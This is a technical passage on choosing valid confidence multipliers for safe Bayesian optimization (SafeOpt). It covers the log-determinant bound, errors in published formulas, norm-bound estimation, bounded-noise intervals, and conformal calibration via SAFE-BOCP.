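If f is a draw from the prior and the noise is normal with variance λ, the residuals are independent and standard normal. Each exceeds 3 in size with probability 0.27%, so a run of 20 measurements has a 5% chance of at least one such residual and a 0.1% chance of two or more. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, for example, a reading of 0 gives z = −3.5. One such residual is a reason to pause and check the kernel, and a second is a reason to stop. The kernel must stay fixed during the run, because refitting it can increase σ and bring an earlier residual back below 3.

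The sum of the squared residuals reveals smaller errors that keep recurring. If the model is correct, this sum averages 20 over 20 measurements and exceeds 31.4 in only 5% of runs. It also says something about the norm. The sum equals the smallest value that ‖g‖² + Σ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))²/λ can take over all functions g in the RKHS. If the noise never exceeds R and λ = R², the true function f gives at most ‖f‖² + t after t measurements, so

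‖f‖² ≥ Σ z² − t

A sum of 80 after 20 measurements proves that the norm is at least √60, or about 7.7, far above a multiplier of 2 or 3. A small sum doesn't prove that the norm is small, because f may be large where the algorithm has not measured. Fiedler and colleagues likewise note that numerical estimates of the norm generally give only lower bounds.

Two further signs leave no room for chance:

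- **Intervals that do not overlap.** If the interval at some input does not overlap an earlier interval at the same input, at least one of them missed the true value. The 2015 algorithm intersects its intervals, so there this shows up as an empty intersection.
- **Readings that differ too much.** If the noise never exceeds R and two readings at distance d differ by more than L·d + 2R, the Lipschitz constant L is too small.

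These signs appear only after a query, which may itself have been harmful. A function can also agree with every prediction until the algorithm queries the input where its value drops. A run without warnings is therefore no evidence that the next step is safe.

### Multipliers tuned by trial

A user can try many multipliers in simulation, where failures harm nobody. The final check needs new test functions, because a multiplier chosen for passing on one set will look better on that set than it is.

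A hard safety constraint rules out testing a multiplier through trials on the real machine. Fiedler and colleagues argue that SafeOpt with a constant found by trial and error is essentially a different algorithm, and that an engineer who copies a constant from earlier projects is doing a form of cautious optimization. They therefore chose not to compare the search performance of fixed and valid multipliers in their main experiments.

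Cautious optimization is reasonable when a failure would take an afternoon to repair, but not when it could injure a patient. In robot learning, where a few crashes may be acceptable, Fiedler and colleagues recommend replacing SafeOpt with methods that allow for crashes and learn from them.

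## Computing a valid multiplier from the data

A user who cannot accept a crash needs a multiplier that a theorem supports, and the classical formulas give values too large to use. The log-determinant bound is often smaller because it uses the kernel matrix K of the data actually collected instead of the worst-case information gain:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The multiplier β is valid for any fixed function f of norm at most B, any λ above zero, and noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The algorithm may choose its inputs based on earlier results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals μ ± βσ contain f at every input and every step, which is what the SafeOpt proof needs.

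### Where the formula comes from

The derivation begins like that of the 2017 formula. The error of the posterior mean at an input x is at most Bσ(x) from smoothing plus σ(x)/√λ times √Q from noise, where Q = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε and ε is the vector of noise values. The 2017 formula then limits Q with the worst-case information gain, while the log-determinant bound uses the kernel matrix itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step of the run,

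Q ≤ R²(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Adding the two error terms and dividing by σ(x) gives β.

The factor 1/√λ in front of √Q is easy to leave out, but it matters because it compensates for the effect of λ on σ. At an input with many readings, σ is roughly proportional to √λ, but the real noise does not depend on the λ that the user enters.

The limit on Q is a self-normalized inequality, which measures the accumulated noise against a scale computed from the data. The proof takes any fixed function g and multiplies the terms exp(g(x)ε/R − g(x)²/2) over all measurements so far. Given the past, each new term has an average of at most 1, whatever rule the algorithm used to pick x. Averaging the product over functions g drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k/λ gives exp(Q/(2R²)) / √det(I + K/λ). This quantity starts at 1, and given the past, its expected next value is at most its current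 value. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the limit on Q. The proof uses a random g, but f remains a fixed function.

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues traced the bound to Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis. They note that machine learning researchers rarely used the bound and that Whitehouse and colleagues recently rediscovered it. The thesis predates SafeOpt, so a computable multiplier was available when the first implementations fixed the value at 2.

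### Computing it during a run

The user fixes the kernel, λ, R, B and δ before the first trial. After each measurement, the program updates the log-determinant of I + K/λ, then computes β and the safe set. Gaussian process code usually already has the Cholesky factor of K + λI, a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = K + λI. The log-determinant is then 2 Σ ln Lᵢᵢ − t ln λ, which takes almost no extra computation. Computing the determinant first and then taking its logarithm can cause overflow. With λ = 0.01 and uncorrelated inputs, the determinant exceeds the largest number that standard floating-point arithmetic can hold at the 154th measurement.

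With several safety functions, the failure probabilities add up, so each function should get its share of δ.

In the running example, K is the identity, so ln det(I + K/λ) is 20 ln 101 = 92.3. Adding 2 ln 100 = 9.2 gives 101.5, whose square root is 10.1. Since R/√λ is 1, the multiplier is 20.1. At a measured input σ is 0.0995, so the half-width is 2.0. With a safety threshold of 0, an input passes after a single reading of 2.02 or more. The 2017 formula as published required a reading of 14.9, which is higher than any possible reading.

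The interval's half-width of 2.0 is still much larger than the real error. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, the error at a measured input is at most 0.198. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, which the theorem also allows, the error stays below 0.44 at all 20 measured inputs with probability 99%, even if f has its full height of 10 at one of them.

For inputs this spread out, the multiplier is almost the same as the 20.2 given by the rescaled 2017 formula. It falls to 15.8 with five readings at each of four uncorrelated inputs, and to 14.1 with all 20 readings at one input.

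The choice of λ has a large effect on the multiplier. The table repeats the running example with R = 0.1 throughout.

| λ | Multiplier | Half-width at a measured input | Half-width far from the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 12.4 |
| 0.01 | 20.1 | 2.0 | 20.1 |
| 0.001 | 48.4 | 1.5 | 48.4 |
| 0.0001 | 149 | 1.5 | 149 |

Every row gives a valid interval for the same function and data, and a larger multiplier can go with a narrower interval. Comparing multipliers is therefore meaningful only at the same λ. Setting λ = R² is a reasonable compromise in this example. The theorem covers one λ chosen in advance, so a user who tries several values during the run and keeps the most convenient one loses the guarantee.

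### Errors in the printed formulas

Anyone who copies the bound from a paper should check it against the derivation, because two widely read versions contain mistakes.

The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues, which introduced the bound to many control engineers, gives the multiplier as

B + R √(ln det(K + λ̄I) − 2 ln δ), with λ̄ = max(1, λ)

The printed multiplier is missing the factor 1/√λ, which appears in an intermediate line of the proof. For any λ below 1, the multiplier therefore does not depend on λ, although σ shrinks as λ decreases. With a small enough λ, the interval shrinks around a noisy average of the readings.

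Even in a simple case, the bound with the printed multiplier can fail 73% of the time, although the theorem guarantees at most 1%. Let f be zero everywhere, so that B = 0 is correct, and take ten readings at one input with normal noise, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The printed multiplier is then 3.41R, and the error of the posterior mean exceeds 3.41Rσ whenever the average of the ten noise values is more than 0.34 of its own standard deviation from zero. With the factor restored, the multiplier is 40R and the failure rate at that input is about 0.006%.

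The mistake also affected the paper's experiments. Fiedler and colleagues report multipliers between 4.20 and 4.98 and describe them as roughly in the range of common heuristics. The appendix gives the settings as B = 2, R = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. Together, these numbers determine the log-determinant, which cannot depend on δ. For the squared exponential kernel, the formula without the factor gives a log-determinant between 14.7 and 14.8 at all four values of δ. The formula with the factor gives 5.1 at δ = 10% and −1.8 at δ = 0.01%, which is impossible. So the code evidently left the factor out too. At δ = 1%, the reported multiplier is 4.45, but the correct one is at least 5.5, and an estimate from the kernel's eigenvalues is about 5.8.

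The error did no visible harm in the tests with the correct kernel, where no function left its interval in any of the 10,000 data sets. λ = 0.5 is close enough to 1 for the error to be modest. But the same paper's experiments with a length scale 2.5 times too long also used multipliers that were too small, at most 4.16 when δ = 1% required at least 5.05. Some of the failures in those experiments may therefore come from the formula and not from the kernel. The paper's control example has noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and if λ matched that noise, the printed noise term was at least 100 times too small.

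The 2024 study by Fiedler and colleagues restores the factor when it restates the 2021 result. However, its preprint then prints Abbasi-Yadkori's version as

B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

The determinant should have a square root, and the equation printed directly below this one is correct only if it does. Omitting the root doesn't harm safety because it makes the multiplier larger (23.9 instead of 20.1 in the running example). *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct version, with 2 ln(√det(I + K/λ)/δ) under the outer root.

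A third problem is the 2021 paper's claim that the bound holds without change if the user enters too short a length scale for a squared exponential kernel. Functions with the longer length scale still have a finite norm under the shorter one, but the norm can grow by a factor of up to (l/l′)^(d/2), where l is the true length scale, l′ the one entered and d the number of input dimensions. For example, a bump with length scale 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel and norm 1.36 under a kernel with length scale 0.2. With four controller parameters, halving every length scale can multiply the norm by 4. A user who shortens the length scales as a precaution should raise B by the same factor, or the guarantee no longer holds.

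The 2021 paper also derives an interval that remains valid when the kernel is wrong by a known amount. When Fiedler and colleagues tested it on functions of norm 2, its average width was about 95. Such functions never exceed 2 in absolute value, so the interval from -2 to 2, which has width 4, is valid without any data.

### SafeOpt with a valid multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues put the log-determinant bound into the original SafeOpt algorithm and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. They ran it with δ = 0.01 on the same 100 functions of norm 10 that they had used to test β = 2, again with 10,000 runs per function. The table compares Real-β-SafeOpt under three assumed norms with the fixed β = 2. Final performance is the function's value at the recommended input, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

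| Setting | Runs that never left the seed | Runs with a violation | Worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

With the correct norm, a million runs produced no violation, although the theorem would have allowed 10,000. The tradeoff was that nearly a third of the runs never started, which leaves an engineer with a safe machine but no improvement on its original controller.

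The performance column understates this problem because the researchers drew each seed from the stretch of safe inputs around the function's maximum, so a run that stays at its seed still scores fairly high. If runs that never start score the same under B = 10 and B = 20, and likewise for runs that do start, the averages imply scores of about 72% for runs that never start and 87% for runs that do. Most of the loss therefore comes from runs that never start, and the rest score only a little lower with the valid multiplier than with β = 2.

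Assuming a norm B of 2.5 instead of 10 led to violations in 13.4% of the runs on the worst function, 13 times the accepted rate. Assuming 20 kept more than two thirds of the runs at the seed. A user therefore has to get B right to within a small factor, and cannot tell from the data of a stuck run that B was too large.

The row for B = 2.5 is also evidence about fixed multipliers. For its main experiments, the paper gives noise of at most 0.01 and λ = 0.01, so R/√λ is 0.1 and the noise term lies between 0.3 and 1.0. This puts the multiplier in this row between 2.8 and 3.5, close to the popular constant 3. For a test on a single function, the paper describes noise ten times larger, which would put the multiplier at 5.5 or more. The smaller multiplier fits the table better, since only 3.2% of the runs with B = 2.5 got stuck, close to the 1.9% for β = 2. If the smaller multiplier is right, a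 constant of about 3 reduces the average violation rate on these functions to a fifth of the rate for a constant of 2, but it still fails in about one run in eight on the worst function.

### Finding a norm bound

With the log-determinant bound, one has to guess B instead of β. In these runs the two are almost equal, because β is B plus a small noise term.

The change still has some advantages. B describes only the function, so a value from a similar machine remains valid when the number of trials, the noise or the accepted risk changes, and the formula accounts for those separately. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues argued that B, unlike a bare constant, has a concrete interpretation as the complexity of the function, and that engineers might derive it from knowledge of their field. By 2024, they had reviewed the known ways to characterize the norm and found none that makes this possible.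 For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but nobody knows how to turn a statement such as "this robot's tracking error changes gradually with the gain" into a number like 10. In 2025, Fiedler and colleagues added that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot be certified as safe in practice while their safety depends on such a number.

Estimating B from measurements is difficult because data mainly provide lower limits on it. The smoothest function that passes through a set of exact measurements has a norm no larger than that of the true function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm, or an upper limit on it, from how the approximation error falls as exact samples accumulate. This works where the user can evaluate the function safely and without noise, for example when a fast approximation has to replace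 a slow control program. It does not work for a drone that can crash under bad settings.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates B during the safe search and proves a safety theorem for the combined algorithm. It deliberately overestimates the norm using the scenario approach, which draws a finite number of random cases, discards some of the most extreme ones, and bounds the probability that a new case exceeds the rest. The guarantee is reliable only to the extent that the random cases match the real machine. The paper also reviews earlier attempts, including a simple extrapolation that gave upper limits in experiments but had no statistical guarantee and required noise-free, evenly spaced samples.

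A simulator is probably the most practical source of a norm bound for most engineers. The user evaluates the simulated performance function on a grid, computes the norm of the smoothest function through those values, and refines the grid until the norm stops rising. Jagdt and colleagues do something similar for a simulated pendulum, estimating the norm conservatively from noise-free samples in a separate step. The user must then add a margin to cover the difference between the simulator and the machine. In a tutorial example, Fiedler and colleagues used a bound of 3 for a function of norm 2. This 50% margin is workable, but judging by the table above, a margin of 100% would stop most searches.

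Whatever the source of B, the user must stop the run if the squared residuals prove that the norm is larger.

### Tighter intervals

The log-determinant bound is wider than necessary far from all data. The posterior mean there is zero whatever the readings were, so noise contributes nothing to the error. Yet the interval in the running example is ±20.1, about twice the ±10 that follows from the norm alone. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) attributes this to the formula expressing the effect of noise entirely through σ, which is largest where the algorithm has not measured. Capping every interval at ±B√k(x, x) removes the worst of the excess.

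The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues contains a second bound that avoids the problem. Its half-width is Bσ(x) plus the term

R ‖(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)‖ √(t + 2√(t ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ))

which vanishes far from the data. In the running example, this gives 10 far away and 1.7 at a measured input. The catch is that the inputs must be independent of the noise. SafeOpt violates this condition from its second query onwards, so the bound can cover only seed measurements that the user planned in advance.

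The 2026 paper on non-Gaussian noise compared its intervals with both alternatives by measuring the size of the uncertain region in 100 simulated runs with up to 1,000 random inputs. The new intervals were tighter than the log-determinant bound in every scenario, but the 2021 bound for independent inputs was up to 7.5% narrower than the new intervals when data were scarce. Random inputs are the easy case, so the comparison does not show how much a safe search would gain.

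### What bounded noise allows

A user who knows a hard limit on the noise can do much better. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, ask for the highest and lowest value that any function of norm at most B can take at x, given the readings and the noise limit. No interval based on the same information can be narrower. They show that the answer has the familiar form μ ± βσ. If every noise value is at most R and λ is the same for all readings, the multiplier is

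β = √(B² + tR²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y)

This formula is valid for every λ with certainty, so it needs no δ. The last term, the sum of squared standardized residuals, reduces the multiplier when the readings are large, because fitting them uses up more of the function's allowed norm and leaves less for other inputs.

In the running example, β is at most √(100 + 20) = 11.0. If f spreads its norm evenly over the 20 measured inputs, so that each true value has magnitude about 2.2, the last term is about 99 and β falls to about 4.6. A valid multiplier can therefore be close to the popular constants, but only once the data account for nearly all of the function's norm.

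The optimal interval uses a separate λ for each reading and each input x. At a measured input in the running example, it is no wider than the reading plus or minus the noise limit of 0.1. The table compares the intervals for the example.

| Interval | At a measured input | Far from the data | Assumption beyond norm 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-determinant bound | 2.0 | 20.1 | Tails like normal noise; any choice of inputs |
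| Bound for independent inputs | 1.7 | 10 | Inputs do not depend on the noise |
| Bounded noise, λ = 0.01 | at most 1.1 | at most 11.0 | No noise value exceeds 0.1 |
| Bounded noise, optimal | at most 0.1 | at most 10 | No noise value exceeds 0.1 |
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 0.2 | 2 | No guarantee at norm 10 |

The bounded-noise result allows noise that is biased, correlated across trials or even chosen by an adversary. Probabilistic bounds assume the noise averages to zero, an assumption that a miscalibrated sensor violates. Lahr and colleagues also point out that users can drop old readings without losing the guarantee, while the probabilistic theorems require a data set that only grows.

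Because the same assumption allows biased noise, repeating a measurement cannot average the noise away. If readings rarely come near the noise limit, the optimal half-width at a measured input stays close to 0.1 however many times the algorithm measures there. The log-determinant interval keeps shrinking, but with 20 uncorrelated inputs its half-width drops below 0.1 only after more than 600 readings at each input. Safe tuning runs with a few dozen trials never take that many readings, so a reliable noise limit is more useful for them than an assumption about averages.

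The optimal interval also takes more computing time, because the user has to solve an optimization problem for each input. In a simulated quadrotor example with a more complicated noise limit, a general-purpose solver took 0.66 seconds on average with 100 measurements and 303 seconds with 1,000. A gradient method suited to the new formula took about 1.5 seconds with 100 measurements and reached almost the same result. At that speed, a grid of 1,000 candidate settings takes about 25 minutes per trial on one processor. The version with a single λ needs no optimization and takes no more computing time than the log-determinant bound.

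### Other recent bounds

*Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (Flynn and Reeb, 2024) keeps the assumption that noise averages out and allows inputs chosen from earlier results, so it suits a SafeOpt run without a hard noise limit. The log-determinant proof adds the worst smoothing error to the worst noise error, although the two may not be able to occur together. Flynn and Reeb instead find the extreme values of f(x) over all functions that satisfy the norm bound and fit the readings well enough. They prove that these intervals are always tighter than the earlier ones for this setting. The user again must solve an optimization problem at each input.

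Jagdt and colleagues address computing time rather than interval width. The time needed for exact Gaussian process calculations grows with the cube of the number of readings, which doesn't matter for 30 flights but does for a controller that learns from thousands of sensor readings. They replace the kernel with a finite number M of sine and cosine functions, so the computing time depends on M. Their valid interval is the log-determinant interval for the simplified kernel plus two corrections for the part of f that the M functions cannot represent. For the squared exponential kernel, they derive a computable upper bound on that part from B and the discarded frequencies.

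In simulations of an inverted pendulum, they chose M so that this limit was a hundredth of the noise standard deviation. Exploration was about as effective as with the exact method, and the computing time barely depended on the number of initial readings. They used B = 20, learned the kernel settings from the initial safe data and then fixed them, so the guarantee also depends on those settings being right. Each of the two state variables had its own 95% interval, so the guarantee for the whole run is 90%.

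Liu and Kok (2026), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, report that chaining gives narrower intervals than the 2021 log-determinant formula. Chaining approximates each input by a sequence of increasingly close reference points and adds up the possible changes in the function from one point to the next. On synthetic data, their 99% intervals scored 1.80 on a measure that combines width with missed test points (lower is better), compared with 3.95 for the 2021 formula.

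But these intervals cannot replace a safety multiplier. One of the theorems behind them bounds the expected maximum of a Gaussian process, and the other bounds the difference between the values at an input and its reference point. Neither theorem covers all inputs and all steps at once, or inputs chosen in response to earlier noise. The algorithm also centres its interval on an average of noisy readings, while the second theorem compares true values. The benchmark was not a fair test of the log-determinant bound, because the researchers fixed the bound's noise level at 0.0001 on data whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

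### How far the noise term can shrink

In the running example, the noise contributes 10.1 to the multiplier of 20.1. If the user had fixed all inputs in advance and cared about only one of them, a noise contribution of 2.6 would give 99% confidence. The larger value is needed partly because the bound must hold for all inputs at all steps, and partly because the algorithm chooses inputs based on the data it has already collected.

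Choosing measurements based on earlier readings creates bias even in a simple procedure. Suppose the algorithm measures an input once, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. If the reading is below the true value, it moves on, and otherwise it measures again and averages. The final estimate is then too low by 0.02 on average, because the second reading reduces the expected error only when the first was too high. SafeOpt behaves similarly when a low reading leads it to stop measuring an input. With many inputs, a sufficiently contrived sequence of queries can accumulate much larger errors.

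Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, proved what was, to their knowledge, the first lower limit on the width of any valid confidence interval for data collected in this way. Their result concerns linear functions. Lattimore's 2023 result extends to kernels and shows that the Abbasi-Yadkori bound cannot be improved in general. His proof treats a continuous-time version of the problem, in which readings arrive as an unbroken stream, and his experiments suggest that the problem is no easier with separate measurements.

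These results are for the worst possible way of choosing inputs. SafeOpt chooses them by one particular rule, and a smaller noise term may be possible for that rule, although nobody has proved one.

A perfect noise term would not help the search much, because safe learning depends mainly on judging inputs close to those already measured. Suppose the algorithm knows that the seed's value is exactly 1, the threshold is 0, and the norm is at most 10. The narrowest possible interval then certifies inputs up to a tenth of a length scale away, the same distance that a multiplier of 10 certifies. Better theory about noise can at most halve the multiplier of 20.1 at inputs far from the data. Reducing the remaining 10 requires the user to know more about the function.

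## Calibrating the multiplier from observed outcomes

Instead of assuming a norm bound B, a user can set the multiplier according to how often earlier intervals or trials failed. The user then gives up the guarantee that a whole run contains no unsafe trial.

### Raising the multiplier after an unsafe trial

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) introduced SAFE-BOCP, which raises the multiplier after unsafe trials and lowers it after safe ones. It builds on online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows intervals based on their past errors. The user chooses the number of trials T and the largest acceptable fraction of unsafe trials, α.

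The algorithm keeps a score Δ, called the excess violation rate. After trial t the score becomes

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(errₜ − a), with a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1)

where errₜ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size that the user chooses. The next multiplier is the number of standard deviations within which a normal variable stays with probability Δ, so Δ = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If Δ is 0 or less, β is 0. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite, no untried input passes the safety test, and the algorithm repeats the seed.

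One of the paper's experiments uses T = 20, α = 0.1 and η = 2. With these values and a starting point of Δ₁ = 0.95, a is 0.051, so each safe trial lowers Δ by 0.10 and each unsafe trial raises it by 1.90.

| Trial | Δ before | β | Outcome | Δ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.96 | safe | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.43 | safe | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.14 | unsafe | 2.64 |

After this failure, the algorithm spends the remaining 17 trials at the seed, because Δ does not fall to 1 until trial 20 begins. If all trials are safe, β reaches 0 at trial 11, and the algorithm then accepts any input whose predicted value is above h. So the rule tends to use up its allowance of failures. Longer runs with a higher target rate recover faster. With T = 50 and α = 0.3, the algorithm leaves the seed again after at most three trials.

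The cap on unsafe trials follows in three steps.

1. While Δ is 1 or more, the algorithm queries only the seed, which is safe, so Δ does not rise.
2. An unsafe trial can therefore happen only while Δ is below 1, and it adds η(1 − a). So Δ always stays below 1 + η(1 − a).
3. Δ also equals Δ₁ plus η times the number of unsafe trials minus a for every trial so far. Combining this with step 2 shows that the run contains fewer than Tα unsafe trials.

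The proof does not use the kernel, the norm or the smoothness of f, so the cap holds even if the Gaussian process is completely wrong. It does assume that the seed stays safe however often the algorithm repeats it, and that the user can tell whether each trial was unsafe. Because the cap does not depend on the model, it is no evidence that the confidence intervals are any good. An algorithm that tried inputs at random until it had used up its allowance, and then returned to the seed, would satisfy the same theorem.

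The proof uses β only where Δ is 1 or more, so the cap still holds if a user sets a floor of 3 for β or uses the log-determinant bound as the floor. The score then acts as a backstop for a fixed multiplier. The algorithm must recompute the safe set at every trial, because step 1 fails for the 2015 rule, which never removes an input.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any α above 0, but steps 1 and 2 require a ≥ 0, which means Tα ≥ 1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η. The target rate must therefore exceed 1/T. With 20 trials it must be above 5%, and a target of 1% requires more than 100 trials. This limit is unavoidable because, without any assumption about f, the first step away from the seed may be unsafe.

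### Noisy and unobserved outcomes

When readings are noisy, an unsafe input can produce a reading above h. The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP therefore counts a trial as unsafe if its reading falls below a higher limit ω. It sets ω so that an unsafe input's reading exceeds ω with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T) per trial. With h = 0, T = 20, δ = 0.01 and normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, ω is 0.33. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then counts every unsafe trial, so their number stays below Tα. This guarantee requires noise that is independent between trials and has a known bound on its upper tail.

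The published proof omits the case where a noisy reading at the seed falls below ω and counts as a failure. The cap still holds because truly unsafe trials happen only while Δ is below 1, and the counting argument works up to the last of them. But if the seed is only slightly above h, false alarms can keep the algorithm at the seed for the rest of the run.

A user who doesn't know the noise tail can estimate it from m recorded noise values and add a margin ψ. The sum falls below the true tail probability with probability at most exp(−2mψ²). In the example above, ψ can be at most 0.0005, so 99% confidence requires about nine million recorded values.

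Sometimes nobody can observe whether a trial was unsafe. For example, a clinical trial may require each new treatment to be no worse than standard care, but a patient who gets the new treatment does not also get the standard one. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) use earlier patients' data to compute an upper limit on the missing outcome. This limit fails with probability ε, so they run SAFE-BOCP with the stricter target (α − ε)/(1 − ε) in place of α. For α = 5% and ε = 1%, the target is about 4%. With four such estimates at 1% each, the target drops to about 1%, which needs a run of more than 100 trials.

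### How SAFE-BOCP performed

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a simulated safety function of norm 1.69. Without noise, the valid SafeOpt multiplier is the norm itself, so SafeOpt ran with 1.69, close to the commonly used 2. When the Gaussian process used a length scale three times too long, SafeOpt's running share of unsafe trials exceeded 30% for much of a 50-trial run. SAFE-BOCP kept that share below its 30% target throughout, and after 20 trials its recommended input achieved 97.5% of the best safe value.

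In the noisy experiments, SafeOpt used a norm ten times too large, so its multiplier was at least 16.9. With the length scale that was too long, it still violated its safety requirement at low noise levels, so even a very large multiplier does not reliably make up for a kernel that is too smooth. The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level.

With the correct kernel and norm, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials in runs of 20 trials and reached 83% of the best safe value. SAFE-BOCP, with a target of 10% unsafe trials, reached 84.5%. A user whose kernel is right therefore gains little from permitting unsafe trials.

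SAFE-BOCP also met its targets in a simulated chemical reactor and in film recommendation on the MovieLens data, where films the user rated below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. SafeOpt with an assumed norm of 3 recommended some unsafe films.

### Rescaling σ on held-out data

An engineer can use past measurements to check the intervals before a run. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) design a controller for processes with a known approximate linear model and use a Gaussian process to learn the rest. They first give a theoretical schedule for β in the form of the 2017 formula. Then they choose a factor s ≥ 1 such that μ ± 1.96sσ contains at least 95% of a set of validation points, and replace σ with sσ. They write that this preserves the guarantee if the validation data are separate from the training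 data and s changes only between runs, but their algorithm allows s to be updated every few steps.

If β follows the schedule, the claim is trivially true, since multiplying σ by any factor of 1 or more only widens a valid interval. The validation data matter only when β is smaller than the schedule requires. The experiments use constant values of β, 2.54 for a simulated two-dimensional system and 2.80 for three simulated water tanks. These equal √(2 ln 25) and √(2 ln(3/0.06)), the values that the normal tail bound exp(−β²/2) gives for one input at one step. They apparently do not come from the schedule, so the safety of these runs depends on the calibration of σ.

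Coverage of 95% on validation points is an average, but the SafeOpt proof requires f to lie inside the interval at every input and every step simultaneously. Suppose there are 1,000 possible settings, and the intervals contain f everywhere except at 50 neighbouring settings on the edge of the safe set. Coverage is 95%, so the procedure leaves σ unchanged. But a safe learning algorithm queries settings near that edge, because σ is large there, and every query among the 50 could be unsafe. If the errors there are 10σ, the intervals would still not contain f after raising β from 1.96 to 2.80.

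The validation points also need to resemble the inputs the algorithm will try. Tonini and colleagues collected 200 initial samples from the water tanks while the system ran near its steady state, but exploration is meant to leave that region.

The size of the validation set matters too. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of outcomes inside the interval and tests it against a binomial distribution. If 38 of 40 independent points lie inside, the observed coverage is 95%, but the true coverage could be as low as 85% at the 95% confidence level.

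In the first three of the two-dimensional experiment's twelve rounds, the nominal 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test points. From the fourth round on, they contained all the test points. No round broke a constraint. If the early errors were roughly normal, raising coverage from 37% to 95% would have required a factor s of about 4, raising a multiplier of 2.54 to about 10. The water tanks were a mild test, because even without a safety layer the level in one tank fell only to 44.8%, just below the 45% limit.

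*GPTreeO* (2024), an R package for Gaussian process regression on data streams, applies a similar rule continuously. It multiplies σ by the factor that would have covered 68% of its most recent errors, starting from a large factor and limiting how fast it can shrink. This is a sensible way to calibrate predictions, but the coverage is again an average over the stream.

### Intervals from sampled functions

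The method that Tokmak and colleagues used on the Furuta pendulum uses neither the norm nor the multiplier.

1. Draw a random function as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, with weights from a distribution that the user specifies.
2. Draw simulated noise, subtract it from the actual readings, and change the weights as little as possible so that the function passes through the results.
3. Repeat this many times. At every input, take the lowest and highest value among the sampled functions as the interval.
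4. Admit an input to the safe set if the lowest value is at least h.

The spread of the samples replaces the norm bound in limiting how far f can deviate between measurements. If f is one more draw from the same source, it leaves the intervals only if it would set a new high or low at some input. In an example with 1,000 inputs, Tokmak and colleagues used 674 samples, of which only 28 were the highest or lowest at any input. A further draw therefore leaves the intervals with a probability of roughly 28/674, or 4%. Their target was at most 10%, with 99.9% confidence over the draw of the samples. The standard theorem, which uses the number of inputs instead of the number of samples that set a high or low, requires 21,338 samples for the same guarantee.

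If the samples at an input are normally distributed, the highest of 674 lies on average 3.1 standard deviations above their mean, and the highest of 21,338 lies 4.0 above. The method's intervals are therefore about as wide as those from a fixed multiplier of 3 or 4 under the same assumptions about f, but the method also works for distributions far from normal.

The safety theorem applies to each step separately. With the 10% setting from the experiments, each new trial is safe with probability at least 90%, so over 20 trials the union bound gives no guarantee. Keeping the total risk of a 20-trial run at 5% would require a risk of 0.25% per step, which would mean many more samples and wider intervals.

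The sampled functions must cover everything the machine might do. If a controller loses stability abruptly at some gain, the basis functions must include sudden drops, which the method permits. Otherwise, no number of samples will include the drop. For the pendulum, Tokmak and colleagues used a rough Matérn kernel with a length scale of one grid step, which helped keep the 20 hardware trials safe. They also note that the sampled functions generally do not follow the exact Bayesian posterior. Treating f as one of them after every measurement is therefore an additional modelling assumption, even if the prior is right.

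*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* also assumes that, at every step and given all the data so far, the norm of f behaves like one more draw from the norms of its random functions.

### Priors learned from related machines

An engineer who has tuned similar machines before can use data from those runs to choose the kernel. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called SaMBO, which keeps the multiplier tied to a nominal confidence level and adjusts σ through the kernel.

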